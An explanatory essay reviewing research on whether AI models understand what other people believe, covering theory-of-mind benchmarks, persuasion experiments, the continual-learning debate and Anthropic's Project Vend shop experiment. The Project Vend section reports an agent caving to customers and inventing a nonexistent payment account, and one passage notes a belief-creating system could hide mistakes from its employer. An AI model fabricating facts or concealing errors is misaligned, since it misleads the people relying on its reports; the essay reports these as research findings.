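Babarczy and colleagues gave stories like this to five models and 30 university students. They also wrote one version of each story with fewer clues, for instance without the statement that the prisoner will certainly lie, and another with added irrelevant facts, such as that he had suffered a concussion. The best model, GPT-4o, did about as well as the students overall, and neither change lowered its scores significantly. The other four models, which were older or smaller, did worse when clues were missing, while the students did not. The irrelevant facts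 lowered the students' scores, and no model was affected significantly more than they were. All the students were reading in a foreign language. Each read only one version, which left about ten students per version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and GPT-4o.

Newer models make hardly any mistakes on these stories. *Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were close to perfect in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), with slight difficulty only on sarcasm and on double bluffs like the prisoner's. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), GPT-5 answered eight stories 15 times each and got all 120 answers right. An earlier group of 50 people got 295 of 400 answers right, or 74%, on the same stories.

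These studies didn't test 2026 frontier models, but testing them this way would tell us little because GPT-5 had already reached the maximum score. The original stories also date from 1994, so models have had plenty of opportunity to learn them from their training text.

### Knowing who saw what

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items of 46 types, in Chinese and English, to look for abilities that the usual tests miss. The newest models, including GPT-5.1, came out in late 2025. The best models scored above 80% overall. Average accuracy was mostly between 90% and 100% on question types that earlier benchmarks had used, but many of the new types were much harder.

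Models did worst on questions about what another person perceives, such as how a scene looks from where she is standing. The median model got about 20% of these right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that many models tended to choose the same wrong answers, perhaps because they described the scene from their own point of view instead of hers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a test about hidden emotions but only 62% on one about judging what someone knows from what she has seen. Children usually learn the link between seeing and knowing before they understand hidden emotions. A model with these scores working as an office manager might notice that Ana is hiding her annoyance but still assume that she has read a memo she never saw.

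The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Tong and colleagues measured how often two trained annotators agreed on an answer, not how well an ordinary group of participants scored. They also told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning in the answer. Some of the failures might disappear if models could work through the scene first.

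A multiple-choice test also reveals only the final answer. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked models to read a story and list what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. They compared each list with a reference list and combined two percentages: precision $P$, the share of the model's beliefs that match the reference, and recall $R$, the share of the reference that the model found. The combined score is

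$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model lists 8 beliefs and 6 of them match a reference list of 12, its precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its $F_1$ is 60%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest $F_1$, 61.6%, although it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3, also from Google, came second at listing beliefs but ninth at answering questions.

Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but still listed beliefs that a character couldn't have had, such as knowledge of an event that happened while she was away. When Bawatneh and colleagues gave models the correct beliefs and asked them to label each one, the models often got wrong whether a belief was private, shared by some characters or known to everyone. They got 56% to 75% of those labels right. Models labelled simple beliefs about the world slightly less accurately than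 beliefs about other people's beliefs, so labelling didn't get steadily harder as beliefs became more nested.

The exact scores deserve little weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its own lists had scored only 72.9% against lists made by people. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched, and replacing it with a Llama model raised scores by 14 to 19 points but changed the rankings much less. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't cover 2026 models either.

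### Games against a thinking opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories. In one, the player, as an employee, decided in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would react to its choices, so a predictable employee did badly. DeepSeek's model shirked almost every time and earned an average of 0.36 per round. The 67 human players earned 0.55 and GPT-5 earned 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

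Some models did much better when the prompt made them predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's earnings rose from 0.37 to 0.56, slightly above the human average. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 58% more, even though its predictions were less accurate than random guessing. The gain may have come from the model becoming harder to predict, since groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Higher earnings therefore don't prove that a model understood the employer better.

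The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, as in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose with the opponent's level, while people's scores fell slightly. Sohail and colleagues also estimated from the moves what each player believed about the opponent, and found that GPT-5 identified the opponent's level more accurately than people did.

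The conditions favoured GPT-5. People had three seconds to choose each move, while GPT-5 could reason first and had the record of earlier moves in its prompt. The opponents were also programs with a fixed depth of reasoning, unlike a printer's owner. The researchers collected the models' data between August and October 2025, so the results don't cover any 2026 model.

### Testing for a causal model of the mind

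A model could do well on all these tests and still give answers that are inconsistent with one another. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that someone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. She can use it to predict what a person will do from what he thinks and wants, and to infer what he thinks or wants from what he does. The causal model should also work in unfamiliar situations. They therefore tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with one another, which it could pass even if its answers didn't resemble human ones.

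Muchovej and colleagues call their first test coherence. A character called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what is in each container, what Jason thinks is in it, and which fruit he likes. The researchers ran all 243 combinations and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to "box" and to "basket". Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a model that always answers "box" is right 85% of the time. GPT-4o passed the test, as its predictions agreed better with a full calculation from beliefs, desires and effort than with the rule of always answering "box".

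The next test moved the same problem to a film festival, with waiting in place of walking and genres in place of fruit. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and they are action films, romances or a mixture. If GPT-4o had an abstract understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to choices, its answers should have matched across the two settings. The correlation between its predictions of Jason's choices in the two settings was only 0.48. For its inferences about his beliefs the correlation was 0.78, and for his desires it was 0.18.

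The last test compared forward and backward reasoning within one setting. In the earlier example, the predictions about which folder Ana would open implied that, once she had opened the old one, there was a 0.97 chance she thought the file was there. If a language model makes those predictions but answers 0.5 when asked for that chance, its predictions and its inference don't come from the same model of Ana.

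Muchovej and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4o, and its inferences didn't match the ones its own predictions implied. In a more lenient test that doesn't assume Bayes' rule, they prompted GPT-4o with a belief or desire it had inferred from an action, and it didn't reliably predict that action. They conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

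The experiment is evidence about only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Muchovej and colleagues tested that November. They expect other language models to perform similarly, and an earlier version of their paper had the broader title *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2025). But they did not test any others, including frontier models from 2026.

The fruit and film problems also aren't quite equivalent. If the box contains both fruits, Jason can take an apple and leave the oranges, but he can't watch a romantic action film without the romance. A sensible person might wait 90 minutes for a pure action film, so some of the differences between GPT-4o's answers may be reasonable. This objection doesn't affect the consistency test, which compares answers within a single setting.

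### Are people any more consistent?

Defenders of the models can reply that people are inconsistent too. Irrelevant details made the students in Babarczy and colleagues' experiment do worse, and the people in *Beyond pass or fail* got a quarter of the Strange Stories answers wrong. Keller and Eisenmann add that people express theory of mind differently depending on culture and neurological diversity, and they cite the view that we should expect a language model's version to differ too.

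That last point is a weak objection to Muchovej and colleagues, who allow for a non-human theory of mind as long as it is consistent. Human inconsistency is a better objection to their pass mark. They expected near-perfect agreement but didn't give the tests to people, so we don't know how far GPT-4o fell short of a normal adult. People might do fairly well, since in Baker and colleagues' food-truck experiment, their average judgments of the student's desires closely matched a single causal model. But averaging over 16 people hides each person's inconsistencies, so we still don't know how an individual would score.

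Another reply is that only performance matters, however a model produces it. This is the right standard for an employer, who needs the manager to be right about Ana and doesn't need a theory of her mind. But it is hard to know how the manager will perform in situations that nobody has tested. A consistent causal model would be a reason to expect good answers there. Without one, the employer needs tests that cover many more office situations, and *CogToM* shows how much a model's accuracy can vary from one situation to another.

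Checking only final answers can also miss mistakes that matter later. A model might correctly predict that Ana will open the old folder but wrongly assume that Ben knows she is mistaken. The manager would then leave it to Ben to correct her. Even a model that gets both beliefs right may fail to act on them, and a test called SimpleToM measures this gap.

Consistency matters less if a model does well across a broad range of realistic cases, but none of these studies shows that the frontier models of 2026 do. GPT-5's results in the games suggest that newer models may not share GPT-4o's weaknesses. Muchovej and colleagues plan to turn their method into an open-source test, which would let other researchers try it on current models and, for the first time, on people.

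## Can AI systems act on what others think and foresee their reactions?

An AI office manager that infers Ana is looking in the wrong folder still has to act on that, for example by telling her before she sends a client an outdated contract. Most tests of theory of mind don't measure this step. Riemer and colleagues argue that such tests work for people but are misleading for language models. People who can predict what a colleague will do normally use that prediction when deciding what to do themselves, so psychologists can take this step for granted. But a language model's answer to a question about a colleague may have little to do with how it then acts.

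### Good predictions and poor replies

Riemer and colleagues found that a language model could predict an opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors but fail to act on its predictions. The opponents made the same move in all 100 rounds, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 predicted 96.8% of the moves. Making the best reply to each prediction would have scored 0.048 points per round less than perfect play. Llama 2's own moves scored 0.971 less than perfect play, about the same as random play, which scores 1 point less. A simple learning program that keeps its results in a table scored only 0.083 less.

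No opponent can exploit random play. It is the standard game-theory solution for rock-paper-scissors, and Riemer and colleagues accept that it makes sense among perfect players. But people play imperfectly, and an agent that works with them loses a lot by ignoring their habits.

Llama 3, also with 70 billion weights, still fell short by 0.238 points per round when it was given the opponent's actual next move and the scoring rules. A 32-billion-weight Qwen reasoning model, which had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, fell short by just 0.074 points, although it predicted only 63.7% of the moves correctly when asked. Its shortfall rose to 0.906 against an opponent that reacted to earlier moves. Accurate prediction was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good play, at least in these models, which are all much older than the frontier models of 2026.

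Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a task depends on adapting to a particular partner. They take the best reply to one partner, use it on another, and measure how much worse it does than the best reply to that second partner. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock is paper. Playing paper loses nothing against that opponent, 1 point against one who always plays paper (a draw instead of a win) and 2 points against one who always plays scissors (a defeat instead of a win). The average loss is 1 point per round, so adapting matters a great deal in this game. In an office, the average loss might be almost zero for most payment reminders, because wording that suits one supplier suits nearly all of them, though not the owner of the printing firm.

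### Mary and the mouldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can both infer what a person knows and apply that to the person's behaviour, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

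| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is too low to be the result of guessing. The models seem to have used information about the mould that Mary didn't have. GPT-4o did this explicitly in another story, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It reasoned step by step that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away, without accounting for how he could know.

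The judgement scores probably overstate the problem, because "Was that reasonable?" can mean reasonable given what Mary knew or reasonable given the facts. Buying mouldy chips is unreasonable in the second sense. But the behaviour questions don't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

Gu and colleagues then reminded the models of their own answers about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, so it had often failed to use information it already had. GPT-4o improved less and still got only 42.2% of the judgements right.

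In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested how much of the gap can be closed in three open models. An 8-billion-weight Llama model recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted only 28.9% of their actions. A reminder raised the latter score to 63.2%, and a brief weight update on one answered question brought it to 69.7%. Showing the model the answered question in its context, without changing any weights, raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. These numbers depend heavily on how researchers ask and score the questions, since Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% for knowledge, 38.5% for actions and 54.6% for judgement with a Llama model of the same version and size.

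An office agent's harness could supply such reminders, for instance by making the model write down what each person knows before it contacts anyone. But the harness would have to pick out the one fact that matters from the thousands that someone in a forty-person firm might have missed, whereas a two-sentence story contains only one such fact.

### Partners who don't know what you know

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), language models control agents that must work together in a simulated house, usually in groups of three. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach that cabinet. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that the agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so failures should reflect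 poor coordination rather than trouble with doors or furniture.

On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Their success rates in single attempts ranged from 3.3% for GPT-5.4 to 8.3% for DeepSeek v3.2. After each attempt, the agents also answered questions about what the others knew, scoring 45.0% on average.

The 0.0% score for succeeding three times in a row adds little to the single-attempt scores. Gemini Pro succeeded in 6.7% of attempts, so if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. The hard tasks also came from a generator that was shown mostly tasks frontier models had failed, so low scores are partly a result of how the tasks were made. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly,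 so there it was better at acting than at reporting what others knew.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven of the 40, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure the teammate who needed to know found out. In one task, the only agent that knew the right table first tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach, then told the one it could reach something irrelevant. An AI office manager with this weakness might move a delivery to Friday without telling the person who needs to know.

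People can coordinate without communicating if one option seems the obvious choice to all of them, which game theorists call a Schelling point. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tested this with two players controlled by the same model. Each player has a profession, both see the same four words, and they win by picking the same word. Suppose a surgeon and a chef see "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "house". If they know each other's professions, both should pick "knife". If only the surgeon knows the other's profession, both should pick "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of surgery. If neither knows, the expected answer is "house", which has nothing to do with either profession.

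Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the expected answer almost every time in the first two conditions. When just one player knew the other's profession, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. The player who knew the other's profession often failed to consider that the other player didn't know theirs. When neither knew, almost every model failed unless prompted to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

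That last condition is somewhat unfair. A surgeon who doesn't know that his partner is a chef can't tell that "oven" is linked to his partner's job, so "oven" and "house" may look equally neutral to him. Also, 12 of the 14 models were open models with at most 31 billion weights. The only frontier model scored almost perfectly, which suggests that others of its size might also do well when one player knows more than the other.

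### Creating a belief and detecting one

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief task by asking models to make someone hold a particular belief. For instance, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model could let him see her go in, send him away, and then move her to the lobby. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people. GPT-5's results varied more than the people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

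GPT-5 was about as good at creating a false belief as at answering questions about a story in which someone already held one, so the gap between literal and functional theory of mind had almost disappeared in this setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had a large gap, with odds of success about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions. All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety, though a system that can create false beliefs could also hide a mistake from its employer.

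Unlike an office manager, GPT-5 controlled what each character saw, and the characters did nothing on their own initiative, so it never had to infer a belief from someone's behaviour. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this kind of inference with a game of hide-and-seek. Two players choose between two options at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The model's opponents were programs that formed expectations about the player, so the researchers knew those expectations at every step and could check the model's estimates against them.

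When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best move 96.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% without them. It was much worse at inferring those beliefs from earlier rounds, and its estimates had more than twice the average squared error of always answering 50%. Making it report the opponent's beliefs didn't reliably improve its predictions of the next move. Agents in the poker sequence of *Continual Learning Bench* similarly struggled to understand their opponents from a record of past hands. The belief tests used only six to 24 matches, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits Slater and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5 did well when it already knew what everyone had seen.

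Successful play was also poor evidence of understanding. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on examples of good moves. As seeker, against an opponent that models how others learn, its average score rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points per 50-round match. A version that also learned to state its reasoning improved too, but in a separate test its predictions of opponents' moves were less accurate than always answering 50%. As hider against GPT-5.4, an opponent it hadn't trained on, the first version lost 14.7 points per match. It had learned moves that worked against familiar opponents. An office manager with similar skills might also manage existing staff well but struggle with a new hire.

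### Predicting a population and predicting a person

Language models can learn to predict people's choices from the records of psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) describes a Llama model with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The model also predicted choices in experiments it hadn't trained on. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on the version published that year, Pirolli acknowledges that Centaur outperformed every specialised model of its tasks, but argues that it is a step towards a theory of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing human choices shows that the model works like a human mind.

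A more practical concern for an employer is that the data come from typical psychology experiments, which provide little evidence about how the owner of a printing firm would react to a reminder.

A simulation can also predict a population accurately but its individual members poorly. Suppose 70% of suppliers would rather get a phone call than an email. A simulation that randomly assigns "phone" to 70% of them and "email" to the rest reproduces that split exactly, but it matches an individual supplier's preference only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Always guessing "phone" would be right for 70% of suppliers, but it would wrongly predict that none of them prefer email.

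A firm needs only averages when it uses a language model to simulate survey respondents or forecast an experiment's result. It could use such a forecast to choose the wording of a letter to all its customers, but not to predict which individual customers will take offence.

A "digital twin" is a language model with the harder task of answering new questions as one particular person would, based on information about that person, such as an interview or earlier survey answers. High accuracy doesn't prove that a twin can do this. If 90% of people give the same answer to a question, a twin that always gives that answer is right 90% of the time without using any information about the person.

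A better test is the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's, which measures whether the twins differ from one another as the people do. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that the twins account for only about 9% of the differences between individuals, however high their accuracy. An office manager that has worked with the printer for six months has better evidence about him than any survey could provide, but it has to recognise when he differs from most people.

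### Does persuasion require a model of the listener?

The results on persuasion look much better for AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for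 a children's charity.

The AI's lead over the debaters may reflect how much information it gave and how quickly it replied, rather than a better ability to read people. It was instructed to provide information and provided far more than the debaters did, averaging 294 words per reply compared with their 54. Its replies also started in under a second, while theirs took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. When the researchers also limited the AI to human speed and message length, the lead disappeared.

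This suggests that the AI won by supplying more facts, without needing to understand its listeners better. But it doesn't show that the AI didn't understand them at all. When speed and length were equal, the AI still matched coached elite debaters, who presumably pay attention to their listeners. A persuader also has to answer the listener's objections, which requires at least some idea of what the listener thinks.

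Researchers could separate the two explanations with the measure that Riemer and colleagues proposed for games. They could give arguments written for one listener to a different listener and see how much of the effect remains. If nearly all of it remained, this kind of persuasion would require little adaptation to individuals.

Persuading people is also different from foreseeing their reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far the AI changed its listeners' views, but the AI didn't have to predict those changes. Most conversations lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the AI didn't have to work with the listener afterwards. An office manager does have to keep working with people, and the owner of the printing firm would probably not respond any better to 294 words about his late delivery than to a short reminder.

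### When people change their minds

After the manager tells Ana that the delivery is coming on Friday, it has to update its record of what she believes, but also remember that she used to expect the delivery on Thursday. She may have asked a temp to come in that day to receive it. If the manager remembers only her current belief, it has no reason to suspect that someone needs to cancel the temp.

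Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six models on written conversations in which someone's beliefs, wishes or intentions change. In their example, Alex assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day until the manager tells him he has to book 24 hours ahead. The models then answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. On average, they correctly answered 63.9% of questions about what a person thought after the change, but only 27.7% of questions about what the person had thought before. They were fairly good at identifying when the change had happened (67.5%).

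The models had the conversation in their context, so a missing record can't explain their errors. Nguyen and colleagues compare the errors to recency bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they heard last. The smaller Llama models scored well below chance on questions about earlier beliefs, as they would if they kept choosing the updated belief. Nguyen and colleagues say the difficulty persists in larger models, but it does shrink. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 12.1% of the earlier-belief questions right, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 40.9%. Both scored much higher on current beliefs, with 57.9% and 71.3% respectively.

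Saxena and colleagues found similar difficulties with a different test, DynToM, in which mental states change over a series of scenes. Answered examples raised the 8-billion-weight Llama model's score from 19.7% to 32.6%. OpenAI's open 20-billion-weight model never scored above 14.4%, about what guessing among seven or eight options would give. Neither study included a frontier model from 2026. Nguyen and colleagues also used conversations written by a language model, with planned changes of mind often signalled by phrases such as "Actually" or "Wait", which are clearer signals than Ana is likely to give.

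The office manager's harness could keep a dated entry for each belief and never overwrite the old one. For example, it could record that Ana expected the delivery on Thursday until the manager's email, and has expected it on Friday since. That would preserve the facts, but the model would still have to recognise that the cancelled Thursday date matters to the temp and that it needs the old entry.

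## Are these gaps what keeps AI agents from doing whole jobs?

In the tests so far, agents gained only modestly from experience and often failed to act on what other people knew. But an employer might reject an AI office manager before either weakness mattered, because it couldn't operate the accounting software or got one invoice in twenty wrong. Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that the inability to learn from experience is the main obstacle.

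### Patel's argument

Patel set out his view in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model. He rated the results 5 out of 10.

Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and less because of raw intelligence. A model stays at the level it started at, and editing its instructions doesn't improve it nearly as much as practice improves an employee. His video editors became very good by noticing what he and the audience liked, without anyone designing a training course for each part of their work. A firm can therefore have a model that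 does many parts of a job passably and still be unable to give it the whole job. Patel, for example, still paid a person to rewrite transcripts.

He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

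Patel (2025) attacked that plan in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work isn't close. This dilemma is too simple, because a company may want models that know common software from the start and learn the rest later. Patel grants that it makes sense to train models once to use browsers and terminals.

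Patel's better argument is about skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel answered that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day.

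This is partly a question of cost. If a training run costs $C$ and saves $v$ each time someone uses the skill, it pays for itself only after $C/v$ uses. A run that costs \$20,000 and saves \$2 per slide needs 10,000 slides to break even. A thousand laboratories sharing a skill would reach that number easily, but one laboratory would struggle to reach it for its own way of staining. Patel's conclusion would weaken if AI systems could set up such training themselves for a few dollars.

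Patel also rejects the explanation that firms are just slow to adopt new technology. He uses the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find work quickly in an economy that is new to them, so an AI with the same abilities should too. But employers already have contracts, references and courts to rely on when they hire a human stranger. A firm may refuse to give an agent its bank password even if the agent would use it well.

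### How well the premises hold up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how well people and models learn from repetition by having them play Earthborne Rangers, a long and complicated board game. People started with low scores, but the best of them had mastered the game after five plays. No model that Epoch had evaluated ever mastered it, according to the results quoted in Blockworks' newsletter *Friday Charts* (2026). This supports Patel's claim that people learn better from practice, though it compares models with the best players, and the newsletter's author thought that GPT-6 Astra hadn't yet been tested on the game.

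Continual learning may not be the last obstacle. Patel concedes that researchers once expected general understanding, reasoning and the ability to learn from a few examples to be enough. Models acquired a good deal of each and still couldn't do most knowledge jobs. He sensibly expects this to happen again. He predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning, but that he will be listing other things that are missing.

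### Researchers who agree

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with this view on Patel's podcast. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, shares Patel's diagnosis and expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, but he thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from solving the problem.

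Richard Sutton gives a more general reason to think that frozen models won't be enough. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he and Khurram Javed defended the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep correcting its approximation for whatever part it is in. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The hypothesis fits office work well, since no training set covers the quirks of a particular office's printer. But it doesn't settle whether the corrections have to go into the weights, because a file of notes could record those quirks.

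### Easier than it looks, or already solved by scale?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports his claim but not the evidence. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning a distraction for clever researchers and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. Experiments with frontier models in 2026 don't yet support his prediction, since the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, but they don't rule it out for larger models.

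Mowshowitz thinks employers haven't tried hard enough. Firms spend enormous sums on training people, and in many jobs a new employee isn't profitable for years. He cites an estimate from Claude Opus that people learn for an hour for every two hours they work, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. Patel's hundred hours are few by comparison. Mowshowitz would invest as much in a specialised system, give it its own tools, and have it ask a supervisor about anything unfamiliar, as new employees are told to do. He also thinks firms would reorganise work around what models can do. A firm could let an agent prepare all payments and keep a person for the eight suppliers who need careful handling, which would save a lot of labour without automating the whole job.

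Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most specific objection in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought something else held AI back on most useful tasks. At the time, models did worse at software engineering than people who had three hours to work, and he blamed poor agent skills and general confusion. People don't learn much about a firm in three hours, so a lack of on-the-job learning can't explain most of that gap. The three-hour figure is long out of date, but the reasoning still applies to any short task that a model fails.

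Greenblatt also disputed that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning works the same way. Models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each event, but he saw both improving. Patel is more doubtful about progress through reinforcement learning and knows of no well-established public trend for it. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain as large as one between GPT generations.

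### Social intelligence as a barrier

Economists identified the other gap, theory of mind, as an obstacle to automation long before language models could hold a conversation. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations in the United States. It proposed three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Four of its nine measures were about dealing with people: negotiation, persuasion, caring for others, and "social perceptiveness", which means noticing how others react and understanding why. Social perceptiveness is close to theory of mind.

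Frey and Osborne, with help from machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to extend those labels to the rest. The model put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. The labels were judgements about what computers would be able to do, so the result shows that experts in 2013 expected work that depends on social skills to resist automation, but it can't confirm that they were right.

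A decade later, the two reconsidered in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that language models could now do some social tasks, especially in text and other remote communication, but argued that people were still better at dealing with others face to face, especially in long-term relationships. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with the first point, since AI beat expert persuaders in written conversations lasting about 15 minutes. On this view, AI could handle much of an office manager's correspondence, but a person would still have to calm the owner of the printing firm over coffee.

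### An AI agent runs a shop

Anthropic tested a whole small job in the spring of 2025. In Project Vend, it worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, and let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. It lost money. Several of its mistakes have more than one plausible explanation:

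| What the agent did | As a learning failure | As a social failure | As something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days | It didn't hold on to its own decision | It gave in to whoever asked | Its training rewarded helpfulness to users |
| Sold metal cubes below cost | It didn't learn from the losses | It took customers' enthusiasm as a reason to please them | It quoted prices without checking costs |
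| Let pass an offer of \$100 for six cans of a drink that cost about \$15 | – | It missed how much the customer wanted them | It didn't look for profit |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | – | – | It made up a fact |

Anthropic reported that learning and memory had been substantial problems. It also suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree, so the model might have kept granting discounts even if it had remembered every earlier one.

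In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop got newer models, a customer records system, better tools for research and stock control, and a second agent as its chief executive. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive helped less, since it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

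This result fits Mowshowitz's view, because the shop improved without any model being trained on its experience. But Anthropic's staff had studied the failures and written the remedies, so people did much of the learning. Patel's point was that an employee does this for herself. And because the models, tools and procedures all changed, we can't tell from the improvement in profits how much each contributed.

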